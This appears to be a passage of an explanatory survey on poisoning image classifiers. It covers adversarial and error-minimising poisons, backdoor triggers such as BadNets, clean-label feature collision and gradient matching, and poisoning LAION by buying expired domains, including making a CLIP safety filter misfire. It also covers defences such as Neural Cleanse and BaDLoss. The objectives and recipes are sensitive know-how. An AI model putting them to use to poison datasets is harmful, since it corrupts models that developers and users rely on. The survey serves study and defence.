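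The proof assumes two equally common classes, features at right angles to one another and core features that suffice for perfect classification. These assumptions rule out the usual explanations, such as a background correlated with the label or core features that carry too little information. In simulations, the effect also appeared with other activation functions, other training algorithms and a non-linear relation between the core features and the label. Zhang and colleagues leave proofs for more than two classes and for more complicated networks to future work.

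For deep networks, the evidence is mostly indirect. After training, the neurons of a ResNet and a vision transformer responded strongly to a few classes and hardly at all to most others, which is the asymmetry the mechanism requires. Zhang and colleagues also added red pixels, unrelated to the class, around CIFAR-10 images, and a ResNet trained on them developed features with visibly different colours. This shows that the colour got into the features, but not how much it would reduce accuracy.

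### A student that copies a robust teacher

Zhang and colleagues first experimented on real pictures. CLIP's image networks perform unusually well on shifted data, such as sketches of the objects in the training photographs. The researchers used one of these networks as a teacher and trained a student with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the teacher's features for every training picture. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features and tested both classifiers on ordinary and shifted pictures. The experiment covered six pretrained networks and eight datasets.

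The students did about as well as their teachers on ordinary test pictures. For shifted pictures, the researchers measured how much more accurate each network was than conventionally trained networks that did equally well on ordinary pictures. By this measure, the students closed only about half of the gap between conventional networks and the teachers on the ImageNet-based sets. They did even worse on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs, and on DomainNet, which includes drawings and paintings.

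So giving a network good features to copy is not enough. Correlations between background and label can't easily explain the gap, because the student should inherit any that the teacher's features contain. The gap also doesn't seem to depend on CLIP having seen the test pictures before, since Zhang and colleagues cite work in which CLIP remained robust when those pictures were removed from its training data.

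I would not read the result as proof of feature contamination, however.

The student was trained to match the teacher's outputs only on the training pictures, and many different networks give the same outputs on those pictures but different outputs on others. The experiment shows that something in training leads to a less robust network. Feature contamination is one possible cause, but the experiment doesn't test it against others. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that training on very diverse pictures, as was done with CLIP, keeps the uncorrelated features but stores them in a form that interferes less with the core ones.

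### Learning from pictures with seemingly wrong labels

A computed perturbation is a different kind of contamination, because it could carry information about a class even if people see only grain. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tested this by training networks on images in which little besides the perturbation matched the label.

A feature f is called useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero, where the label y is +1 or −1. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each picture. If the average is 0.3 and the attacker can lower it by 0.1, the feature is robustly useful. If the attacker can lower it by 0.5, the feature is useful but not robust, and the attacker can turn it into evidence for the wrong class.

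Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, chose a new class for each training picture, and used a gradient attack to change the picture slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class. They then labelled each changed picture with its new class. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled, since a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on clean pictures with their correct labels.

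| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and labelled with it | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a fixed class for each original class and labelled with it | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The most striking result is in the last row, where the CIFAR-10 network classified 43.7% of the clean pictures correctly, more than four times the rate of guessing. If every dog is labelled "cat", a network can fit the training set by learning to call anything that looks like a dog a cat, but it will then get clean dogs wrong. The CIFAR-10 network must therefore have learned the features that the perturbations added, and these features must also occur in clean pictures of cats.

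In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed the non-robust features. They started from unrelated pictures and adjusted them until an adversarially trained network computed the same features from them as from the real training pictures. A network trained in the ordinary way on the adjusted pictures had some robustness to attack. When they used an ordinary network to build the pictures instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. Vulnerability to attack therefore depends at least partly on which features the training data contain.

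### Features or bugs

Goh (2019) objected in *Robust Feature Leakage* that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. If the labels are assigned at random, the feature is initially unrelated to them. The attack then raises it by 0.1 in pictures labelled "cat" and lowers it by 0.1 in pictures labelled "dog", and a network can learn from that difference.

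To measure the leak, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. With randomly assigned labels, it reached 23.5% on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, so part of the 63.3% may come from robust features. (Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, which matches the ImageNet result rather than the CIFAR-10 one.) With fixed labels, it reached only 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. The objection weakens the random-label result in the second row of the table, but not the fixed-label result in the third.

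Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some perturbations contain nothing a new network can use. His attack fools one network while ten others trained for the same task still answer correctly. These perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time and a newly trained one 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD perturbations fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with fixed labels, moving each CIFAR-10 class to the next one.

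| Perturbation | Clean pictures assigned their true class | Clean pictures assigned the next class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The first column shows how much a network relies on the perturbations, and the second shows how much it relies on the visible objects. With Nakkiran's perturbations, the networks learned almost entirely from the objects.

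In their reply to Nakkiran, Ilyas and colleagues accept that both kinds of perturbation exist and say they never claimed otherwise. They point out that perturbations without learnable features also fail to transfer, which fits their view that networks share non-robust features. They add that their own networks relied more on the perturbations than on the objects. The table shows this greater reliance on perturbations for PGD with the L2 budget but not with the L-infinity budget. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) keeps the distinction between the two kinds of perturbation and calls those without learnable features "adversarial bugs".

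Nakkiran also showed that wrong labels combined with slight pixel noise can make a network fragile. He trained a ResNet-18 to tell black pictures from white ones, with a little random noise on every pixel and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel in this task. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, before it had fitted the wrong labels. Once it had fitted 99.9% of its training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer on almost every test picture. The effect required both the noise and the wrong labels.

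### Adversarial examples as poisons

Leaving the labels correct can turn the Ilyas experiment into an attack. If every dog image is perturbed towards "cat" but keeps the label "dog", a network can learn to associate the cat-like pattern with "dog". It may then classify a clean image of a cat as a dog. Nakkiran pointed this out in 2019, and Fowl and colleagues developed it into a method for spoiling whole training sets.

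The poisoner wants the perturbations δ that give the trained network the highest loss on clean test pictures. But the network's weights depend on the perturbations, so every small adjustment would require training a new network. Fowl and colleagues replace this with an ordinary attack on one network that has already been trained on clean pictures and whose weights θ* stay fixed:

maximise over δ: sum of J(x + δ, y; θ*)

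In a second version, each class y has an assigned wrong class g(y), and the attack moves the picture towards it:

minimise over δ: sum of J(x + δ, g(y); θ*)

The perturbations were computed with 250 steps of PGD, and new networks were trained on the perturbed images. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean test images.

| Perturbation of the training pictures | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
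| None | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Away from the correct class, up to 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Away from the correct class, up to 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Towards an assigned class, up to 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Towards an assigned class, up to 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

The network's 6.25% accuracy is below the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, so it had learned something incorrect. When Fowl and colleagues relabelled the poisoned pictures with the classes that the first network predicted for them, new networks trained on the relabelled pictures did almost as well as networks trained on clean data. On ImageNet, the version with assigned classes was much more harmful than the version without them. Fowl and colleagues suggest that the other version pushes most pictures towards a few classes, which makes the perturbations poor predictors of the label, so the network does not learn to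 use them.

Adversarial training also uses perturbed pictures with correct labels, yet it protects a network. It computes new perturbations throughout training, always against the network's current weights. A poisoned picture keeps the same perturbation from start to finish, so the network can learn it as a feature.

### Pictures with nothing left to learn

Huang and colleagues went in the opposite direction and computed noise that makes the training pictures too easy. Their purpose was to let people publish photographs that are useless for training. The objective has two minimisations where adversarial training has a minimum and a maximum:

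minimise over the weights: average of [ minimum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of J(x + δ, y) ]

To make error-minimising noise, the program trains a network for a few steps, then holds it fixed while PGD changes each picture to lower the loss. It repeats both stages until the network makes hardly any errors. A network trained on these pictures has a low loss, so training has little to correct. The correction to the score of the right class is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network already gives that class. For the tabby at the beginning, p is 57%, so 1 − p is 0.43. Noise that raises p to 99% reduces it to 0.01.

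When each training image had its own noise, a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images fell from 94.77% to 19.93% for CIFAR-10 and from 60.42% to 12.20% for a set of 100 ImageNet classes. Using one noise pattern per class lowered accuracy further, to 16.42% and 2.70%, but such a pattern is easier to discover.

The two papers report conflicting results for adversarial noise generated separately for each image. Huang and colleagues found that it did not stop a network from learning, whereas Fowl and colleagues found that it reduced accuracy to 6.25%, compared with 19.85% for error-minimising noise. Both used a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and a perturbation limit of 8/255. However, Fowl and colleagues used 250 PGD steps instead of 20 and allowed for the random crops and flips of later training, so the weaker attack used by Huang and colleagues may explain the difference.

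Error-minimising noise works well only if it covers all the data. Huang and colleagues added the noise to part of the CIFAR-10 training set, then compared a network trained on the whole set with one trained only on the images without it.

| Protected share | Trained on everything | Trained on unprotected pictures only |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.38% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 93.10% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 91.90% | 89.77% |
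| 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 19.93% | |

The protected pictures seem to contribute a little, since including them raised accuracy by 0.5 to 2.6 points every time, although Huang and colleagues conclude that they contribute nothing. This is still a fair result for somebody who wants to keep a company from using their pictures. Ruining the company's model would require control of nearly the whole training set. Protecting one complete class also works. When all the bird pictures contained noise, the network failed to recognise clean birds but did well on the other classes.

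### Fawkes and protected faces

A face recognition system may get most of its pictures of a person from one source. Fawkes, a program Shan and colleagues presented in 2020, alters a person's photographs before that person publishes them. Huang and colleagues describe it as a targeted adversarial attack against unauthorised face recognition. Suppose a system measures a feature that is 0.2 in normal photographs of Anna and 0.8 in those of another woman. If the altered photographs of Anna give 0.7, a system trained on them learns to associate Anna with values near 0.7 and doesn't recognise her when a street camera's image gives 0.2. If the training data also includes unaltered photographs of her, the system can learn the right value. According to Huang and colleagues, the Fawkes paper reports this limitation.

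Huang and colleagues added their own noise to photographs of 50 people in a collection that also included 10,525 others. A system trained on the collection recognised 16% of clean photographs of the 50, compared with 86% for everyone else. Fowl and colleagues reduced the 16% to 8% with adversarial poisons.

Many systems, however, decide whether two photographs show the same person by checking how close their features are, without learning any names. This still worked well for the 50 protected people, because the network had learned from the other 10,525 how to tell faces apart. The method broke down only when Huang and colleagues protected every face in the training set, which a few people altering their own photographs can't do. The chance that a matching pair scored higher than a non-matching one then fell from 99.75% to 53.21%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

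### Defences against unlearnable pictures

Anyone who publishes a protected picture has to choose the noise beforehand, while the company that collects it can choose its training method years later. Huang and colleagues found that altering the pictures during training, for instance by erasing regions, raised accuracy on fully protected CIFAR-10 to at most 58.51%. Adversarial training raised it to about 79%. This method trains the network to resist small changes to every pixel, so it can't rely on a pattern made of such changes. The accuracy is still lower than the roughly 95% that a network reaches when trained normally on clean pictures.

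*Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) responded with noise that keeps the loss low even under attack:

minimise over the weights: average of [ minimum over δ of maximum over δ′ of J(x + δ + δ′, y) ]

Here δ is the protective noise and δ′ is the perturbation that adversarial training will add. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) note that δ needs a larger budget than δ′, and that the protection fades as the company raises its budget for δ′. They propose putting a tiny visible sticker on each picture instead. Adversarial training with an L-infinity budget doesn't prepare a network for such a sticker, as the 20-pixel tests in the previous section also showed.

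Other defences need no adversarial training. In 2023, Liu, Zhao and Larson proposed compressing the pictures, which can remove faint patterns along with some real detail. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) examines pretraining as a weakness of unlearnable examples. A network that has already learned good features from other pictures depends less on the protected ones. New defences were still appearing in October 2026, including *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026).

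### Poison that shows up only under noise

A developer who tests the network on clean pictures will notice the poisons described so far, because the network does well in training but badly on the test. *Deferred Poisoning* (He, Tian and colleagues, AAAI 2026) describes a poison meant to pass this test. A network trained on it should recognise clean pictures normally but fail when they are slightly altered.

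The method is meant to produce a loss that is low at each training picture and rises steeply around it. Suppose two networks have the same loss of 0.1 on a training picture, and a change of size d raises it to 0.1 + ½ · k · d², where k is the curvature. In the network with k = 2, a change of 0.2 raises the loss to 0.14, and the correct class keeps a probability of 87%. In the network with k = 50, the same change raises the loss to 1.1 and leaves the correct class with 33%.

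To compute the poison, He and colleagues minimise

J(x, y) + J(x + δ, y) − Q(x + δ, y)

The first two terms keep the network accurate on clean and poisoned pictures. Q measures the curvature of the loss as the sum of the squares of all its second derivatives with respect to the pixel values. The program alternates between training the network on the first two terms and adjusting the perturbations on the last two. Computing Q in full takes about 8 seconds for a CIFAR-10 picture, so He and colleagues instead measure the curvature along a single direction, which takes 0.008 seconds.

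The victim's own training doesn't include Q. The argument explains why high curvature is harmful but not why a new network should acquire it from the poisoned pictures, so the evidence for that comes from the experiments. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after poisoning with changes of up to 3/255. The FGSM attack changed the test pictures by at most 1/255, a smaller limit than the one used for poisoning.

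| Network | Training pictures | Clean test pictures | Gaussian noise | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Clean | 89% | 80% | 65% |
| VGG16 | Poisoned | 75% | 45% | 14% |
| ResNet-18 | Clean | 81% | 60% | 60% |
| ResNet-18 | Poisoned | 76% | 41% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | Clean | 78% | 63% | 58% |
| ResNet-50 | Poisoned | 73% | 37% | 29% |

Gaussian noise lowered the accuracy of the clean VGG16 by 9 points and that of the poisoned one by 30. The clean ResNet-18 lost 21 points and the poisoned one lost 35. Three other kinds of random noise also harmed the poisoned networks more than the clean ones. An attacker who uses this poison therefore doesn't need access to the images at test time, because noise from a poor camera can cause the errors.

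The claim of normal accuracy holds better on TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, than on CIFAR-10. The poison lowered the accuracy of three networks by at most one point each on TinyImageNet, but it lowered VGG16's by 14 points on CIFAR-10, which a developer with a clean network for comparison would notice. The clean ResNets in this study were also unusually weak, at 78% and 81%, whereas Huang and colleagues and Fowl and colleagues reached about 94% with the same designs. It is therefore uncertain how much the poison would harm a well-trained network. PGD is normally a stronger attack than FGSM but did less damage in these tests, so it was probably set up poorly, and the true robust accuracy of all these networks may be lower.

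Common defences only partly helped. He and colleagues measured the smallest change DeepFool could use to fool the ResNet-18, relative to the size of the picture. Poisoning reduced it from 1.24% to 0.39%. Adversarial training on the poisoned pictures raised it to 0.79%, and randomised smoothing to 0.92%. Training that directly penalises curvature raised it to 1.54%, above the clean network's value, but lowered accuracy on clean pictures to 71%.

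## Training images altered to plant a chosen error

The poisons in the previous section make a network worse at recognising pictures in general. Other attackers want a network that works normally except in one situation, such as when a stop sign has a yellow sticker on it. A developer is unlikely to notice the error because ordinary test pictures don't contain the sticker.

### A pattern and a new label

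The attacker usually plants the error with a trigger, a pattern that later makes the network give a chosen answer. To add the trigger to a training picture x, the attacker computes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

Here t is the pattern, and the mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1. The picture is unchanged where m is 0, and the pattern replaces it where m is 1. Values in between blend the two, so a white pattern (t = 1) with m = 0.1 changes a pixel value of 0.3 to 0.37. The attacker usually gives the altered pictures the label that the trigger should produce, such as "dog".

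A white patch of 3 by 3 pixels covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the attacker adds the patch to 500 of the 50,000 training pictures, changing 4,500 of about 51 million pixels, or fewer than 1 in 10,000.

The network learns the patch because nothing else in the pictures explains their labels. The 500 pictures show ships, frogs and cats, and the patch is all they share apart from the label "dog". One filter is enough to detect it. If the filter gives each of the 27 colour values under the patch a weight of 1 and has an offset of −26, it responds to the white patch with 1. For a bright sky with an average value of 0.95, the sum is −0.35, which ReLU sets to zero. (Completely white snow would set the filter off, so a pattern that rarely occurs in photographs makes a better trigger.)

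An attacker who poisons the training images can choose almost any pattern, because training creates the feature that responds to it, whereas an attacker using an adversarial patch has to compute one that exploits features the network already has.

### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) made triggers widely known with an experiment in *BadNets*. They considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network and checks only its accuracy on clean pictures.

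For handwritten digits, one of their triggers was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every clean picture. They trained a network for each of the 90 ways to mistake one digit for another. With the pixel lit, the networks made the intended mistake at least 99.91% of the time. On clean digits, their error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points above a normal network's. In another version, the trigger made the network label every digit as the next one, so it still had to recognise the digit before giving the wrong answer. It gave the intended wrong answer more than 99% of the time. The attack worked even when altered pictures made up only 10% of the training set, though that is a large share by later standards.

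Gu and colleagues then trained a detector for American road signs to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. Each trigger was about the size of a Post-it note.

| Trigger | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed limit signs | Stop signs with trigger classified as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (normal network) | 90.0% | 88.3% | |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
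| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The overall accuracy would pass most checks, but a customer who looked at each class separately could have become suspicious, because accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell by 4 to 12 points. The researchers also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it note stuck on it. In that single photograph, the network classified the stop sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

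The planted feature can survive later training. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of such a network on clean pictures of Swedish signs, the yellow square still lowered its accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%. A network without the planted feature dropped only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The attacker no longer controlled which wrong answer the retrained network gave, but the neurons that responded to the square were still active.

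### Triggers for each kind of contamination

Triggers can take forms similar to the kinds of contamination described earlier. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes patches, blended patterns, natural attributes such as an accessory, and transformations such as slight warping. In image-scaling attacks, the trigger appears only after the software resizes the picture.

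| Contamination of a test picture | Corresponding trigger | Visibility | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Noise-like pattern blended into the whole picture | Looks like grain | 97% in image files, below 9% after a camera has photographed the screen |
| A few changed pixels | One bright pixel in a corner | Easy to overlook | Above 99.9% on digits, but not learned in one test on road signs |
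| Computed noise | Pattern optimised for the chosen class | Faint | 91% on CIFAR-10 |
| Printed patch | Sticker or printed picture | Obvious | 90% to 94% on road signs |
| Unrelated object | Glasses, clothing or another everyday object | Obvious but unsuspicious | Often high, but depends on position, angle and picture quality |

The first row comes from *Invisible Poison*, by Ning, Li and colleagues. They made a trigger picture look like noise and mixed it in equal parts with training pictures of the chosen class. With 50 of 5,000 training pictures altered, the trigger worked on 97.2% of image files. When they showed the altered pictures on a screen and photographed them, the rate dropped to 6.2%, presumably because the camera's noise and blur destroyed the fine pattern. A different trigger, which they call adversarial, still worked on 95.8% of the photographs. They say the poisoned training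 pictures look almost identical to the originals to a person, which seems optimistic because an equal mix halves the original's contrast.

Abbasi and colleagues see a general trade-off in which triggers that are harder to notice often survive printing, photographing or heavy editing less well. An everyday object avoids much of this problem because it can be plainly visible without looking suspicious. But if the trigger is sunglasses, anyone who wears them can set it off, so the attacker risks the error turning up in an ordinary test.

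Triggers can also affect one another. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, put seven triggers into the same CIFAR-10 training set and six into a set of German road signs. The networks learned all of them reasonably well and lost little accuracy on clean pictures. On the road signs, a network did not learn the single-pixel trigger when it was the only one, but with the other five present, that trigger worked more than 90% of the time.

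### Altered pictures with correct labels

Someone who looks through the 500 altered pictures in the first example will find ships labelled "dog". To test how well people spot such poisons, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, gave 48 professional annotators sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with 100 poisons in each. The annotators missed 10.8% of the poisons in which both the picture and the label were wrong. At that rate, about 54 of the 500 would remain. When only the pixels had changed and the label was correct, they missed more than 86%, compared with the 90% expected from flagging a random tenth of the pictures.

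One form of clean-label poisoning adds the trigger only to pictures that already belong to the chosen class, such as dogs. The network learns the trigger less readily in this case, because it can predict the label from the dog itself. Attackers compensate by optimising the trigger pattern or by selecting the pictures in which it has the most effect.

Another form needs no trigger. The attacker picks one photograph, the target, that the finished network should misclassify, and never has to alter it. In Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, the attacker starts from a base picture of the class that the target should receive and looks for the poison x that minimises

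‖f(x) − f(target)‖² + β · ‖x − base‖²

where f(x) is the list of features just before the last layer. The first term makes the poison resemble the target in its features, and the second keeps it close to the base in its pixels. A person sees a frog and labels it "frog", while the network computes nearly the same features as for an aeroplane. The name for this is feature collision.

In the stripe detector, suppose the target is a tabby with a stripe feature of 0.45 and the base is a plain cat with a feature of 0. The best poison then has a feature of 0.45/(1 + β), which is 0.41 for β = 0.1. Suppose also that the last layer puts its threshold halfway between the most striped plain cat and the least striped tabby in the training set. If these have features of 0 and 0.80, the threshold is 0.40 and the network classifies the target correctly. Adding the poison to the training set with its correct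 label, "plain", moves the threshold to about 0.60, so the network classifies the target as "plain" too.

In a row of four pixels, this poison requires changing each pixel by 0.20, which is easy to see. If the same feature depended equally on 3,072 values and ‖w‖ were still 1, changing each value by 0.007 would be enough.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the attack on a network that distinguished dogs from fish. They kept the features of InceptionV3, a pretrained convolutional network, and trained only a new last layer on 1,800 pictures plus one poisoned picture. They repeated this for 1,099 targets, and the attack succeeded every time. The network gave its wrong answers a median probability of 99.6%, while its accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Limiting the change to 2 of the 255 brightness steps did not lower the success rate.

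This setting was unusually favourable to the attacker, who knew the features exactly. The last layer also had 2,048 weights for 1,801 pictures, so it could fit every picture, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues say that a perfect success rate is not generally possible.

### Fifty poisons and a faint overlay

The same method failed with one poisoned image when Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers, because the collision depends on particular weights and training changed them. The network changed its early filters rather than its decision boundary, so the poisoned frog again had the features of a frog and the aeroplane was still classified as an aeroplane. In the stripe example, the new weights would respond to real stripes but hardly at all to a faint pattern of 0.007 per value.

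To prevent this separation, the researchers blended the target into each base picture before computing the poison:

base′ = 0.3 · target + 0.7 · base

This is the trigger formula with m = 0.3 everywhere and the target photograph as its own trigger. The attack also used about 50 poisoned images made from different base pictures. The network can separate one poisoned frog from the aeroplane by some detail of that frog, but across 50 different frogs, the traces of the aeroplane are what most consistently distinguishes them from ordinary frogs. Training then pulls the real aeroplane towards the frogs.

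With 50 poisons, the attack made a network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. It made the network classify randomly chosen aeroplanes as frogs 53% of the time, and 70% of the time when the targets were the aeroplanes the network had been least sure about. In the example the researchers examined, the attack failed without the overlay, the feature collision or the variety of base pictures. Making all the poisons from a single frog amounts to adversarial training on that frog, which teaches the network to ignore the changes.

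The overlay is sometimes visible, particularly when an aeroplane shows through a frog. The network was also small, with 74.5% accuracy, and started from weights already trained on the task, so the result is weak evidence about large networks trained from scratch.

### Surrounding the target and matching gradients

Two later methods are more reliable. Bullseye polytope surrounds the target with poisons in feature space, so that the average of their features lies close to the target's. In a linear layer, the score of an average of feature vectors is the average of their scores. If the poisons have "frog" margins of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, a target exactly at their average has a margin of 0.5 and is also classified as a frog, even though no single poison's features match the target's.

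Gradient matching, which Geiping and colleagues published in 2021, does not try to control the features. It looks at how each training picture changes the weights. Let g be the gradient, with respect to the weights, of the loss for giving the target the attacker's wrong label, and let h be the average gradient of the poisons with their correct labels. The attacker changes the poisons' pixels to maximise

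cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ · ‖h‖)

A training step of size η on the poisons changes the target's loss for the wrong label by about −η · (g · h). If both gradients have length 2, the cosine between them is 0.5 and η is 0.1, this loss falls by 0.2 in one step. Learning the correct labels for the poisons therefore also trains the network to give the wrong label to the target. Separating the poisons from the target in feature space, as in the frog experiment, is no longer an obvious way to avoid this error.

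The attacker has to compute the gradients on their own network and hope that they stay aligned during the victim's training. *SAGE*, the October 2026 paper on cleaning training data, tested all three methods on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons each and no defence. The table gives the share of 20 attacks that succeeded.

| Method | Victim's training | Changes up to 8/255 | Up to 16/255 | Up to 22/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
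| Feature collision | From pretrained features | 15% | 25% | 35% |
| Bullseye polytope | From pretrained features | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 75% | 95% | 100% |

Feature collision did far worse here than on pictures of dogs and fish. One likely reason is that a last layer with 512 features and ten classes has about 5,000 weights, too few to fit all 50,000 pictures. Gradient matching succeeded in the harder setting, where the attacker knew the network's design and training procedure but not its final weights.

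### How much of a web-scale dataset an attacker could buy

All these attacks require the altered pictures to get into the training set. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how an attacker could ensure that they do. The largest image collections are only lists of web addresses and captions, and everyone who uses one has to download the pictures themselves. When the owner of a web domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses.

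The researchers looked up every domain in the collections and counted the pictures on domains that had expired and were for sale. Each number of pictures in the table is the buyable share multiplied by the size of the collection.

| Collection | Pictures on expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 | Number of pictures | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 | at least 7 |
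| COYO-700M (2022) | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 | at least 5 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 | at least 10 |
| CC-3M (2018) | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 | at least 29 |
| VGG Face (2015) | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 | at least 3 |
| PubFig (2010) | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 | at least 15 |

An attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 pictures, for $60 a year. Carlini and colleagues checked whether anybody still downloaded the collections by buying six domains for each and counting the computers that requested nearly all the pictures listed on those domains. They served no pictures, so they did not poison anyone's data.

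New collections are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to assemble, and by its release day, $1,000 would already have bought 0.1% of it.

### Poisoning a CLIP-type model

An attacker who buys a domain cannot change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can choose domains by their captions. Someone who wants a model to classify a particular photograph as a taxi can place it at addresses whose captions mention taxis. Captions that accurately described the original pictures then mislabel the new one.

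Carlini and colleagues simulated this with OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the collection, and trained a model on it. The model gave the chosen photographs the attacker's label 60% of the time. They tested ten classes, so this may represent only six successes. In a second experiment, they tried to make a safety filter treat a chosen picture as indecent and succeeded more than 90% of the time. Both experiments used captions from domains an attacker could have bought for $1,000 in total.

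Many developers build on a model that somebody else has published. According to Abbasi and colleagues, an attack called BadEncoder plants the trigger in a pretrained image network, and classifiers built on that network inherit it. Checking their own training pictures does not protect these developers from the attack.

Carlini and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had used expired domains to poison CC-3M or LAION-400M. They recommend publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for every picture, so that a download program can reject any picture that has changed. But harmless changes are very common. By August 2022, about 183 million pictures in LAION-400M no longer closely matched the originals, often because a site had resized or replaced them. A strict check would have discarded all of these, about 45% of the collection.

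### Searching for outlying features

A hash shows only whether a picture has changed since someone listed it. It can't reveal a picture that was already poisoned by then, so many detection methods look for unusual features instead.

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, trains a network on the suspect data and computes the features of all the pictures in a class. It finds the direction in which these features vary most and removes the 15% of pictures that lie furthest out along it. Suppose the features of 5,000 real dog pictures have a variance of 1 in every direction, and those of 500 other pictures with a trigger and the label "dog" are shifted by 5 in one direction. The variance in that direction rises to about 3.1, so the method finds it easily. With only 25 such pictures, it rises to 1.12. Real features vary more in some directions than in others, so the method would probably pick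 a direction that separates large dogs from small ones instead.

Removing 15% also discards 7,500 CIFAR-10 pictures, even if none are poisoned. Activation clustering, a related method, splits the features of each class into two groups and removes the smaller one if the two look distinct. It can fail if the poisoned pictures do not form a separate group.

Both methods failed on the training sets with several triggers. Spectral signatures was the best of the six existing defences on CIFAR-10, but three of the seven triggers still worked almost every time. Alex and colleagues propose BaDLoss, which instead follows the loss of every picture during training. A poisoned picture's loss may be unusually low because the trigger is easy to learn, or unusually high because the trigger contradicts the rest of the picture. BaDLoss compares each picture's loss over 30 rounds of training with the losses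 of 250 pictures known to be clean, and removes the 40% of pictures that differ most.

This defence reduced the average success rate of the triggers to 7.98% on CIFAR-10 and 10.29% on the road signs, compared with 64.48% and 84.28% for the other defences. Only about 8% of the CIFAR-10 pictures were poisoned, so at least 16,000 of the 20,000 removed were clean. Accuracy on clean pictures fell only slightly, but losing so much data could matter more in a collection with many rare classes.

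### Reconstructing the trigger

Neural Cleanse, published in 2019, examines the finished network. For every class y, it searches for the smallest mask and a pattern that together turn clean pictures into that class:

minimise over m and t: average of J((1 − m) · x + m · t, y) + λ · (sum of m)

Making a network label arbitrary pictures "dog" normally requires changing a large area of each picture, but a planted trigger needs only a few pixels. If the mask of pixels to change is around 100 pixels for nine other classes and only 9 for "dog", then "dog" is far below the median, and its mask shows roughly where the trigger is. The defender can then add the reconstructed trigger to clean pictures, keep their correct labels, and retrain the network to ignore it.

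The comparison with the median fails when most classes have a trigger. In the CIFAR-10 test by Alex and colleagues, each of the seven triggers had its own class, so only three of the ten classes had none. If the seven masks were all small, the median would be small too, and none of them would stand out. This cannot be the problem on the road signs, where only six of 43 classes had a trigger. Several of those triggers covered the whole picture, so searching for a small mask meant searching for the wrong kind of pattern.

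Other attacks use a generator to compute a different trigger for every picture, so there is no single pattern to reconstruct. Feature collision and gradient matching use no trigger.

Neural Cleanse also needs clean pictures, and Zeng and colleagues found that it works less well when some of them are poisoned. With 1,000 clean pictures of road signs, it lowered a trigger's success rate from 97.4% to 18.8%. When 30 of the 1,000 were poisoned, the trigger's success rate after the defence was 62.7%. Another defence, which looks for unusual frequencies, found 99.95% of the poisons when it had 100 clean examples, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned.

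### Comparison with verified examples

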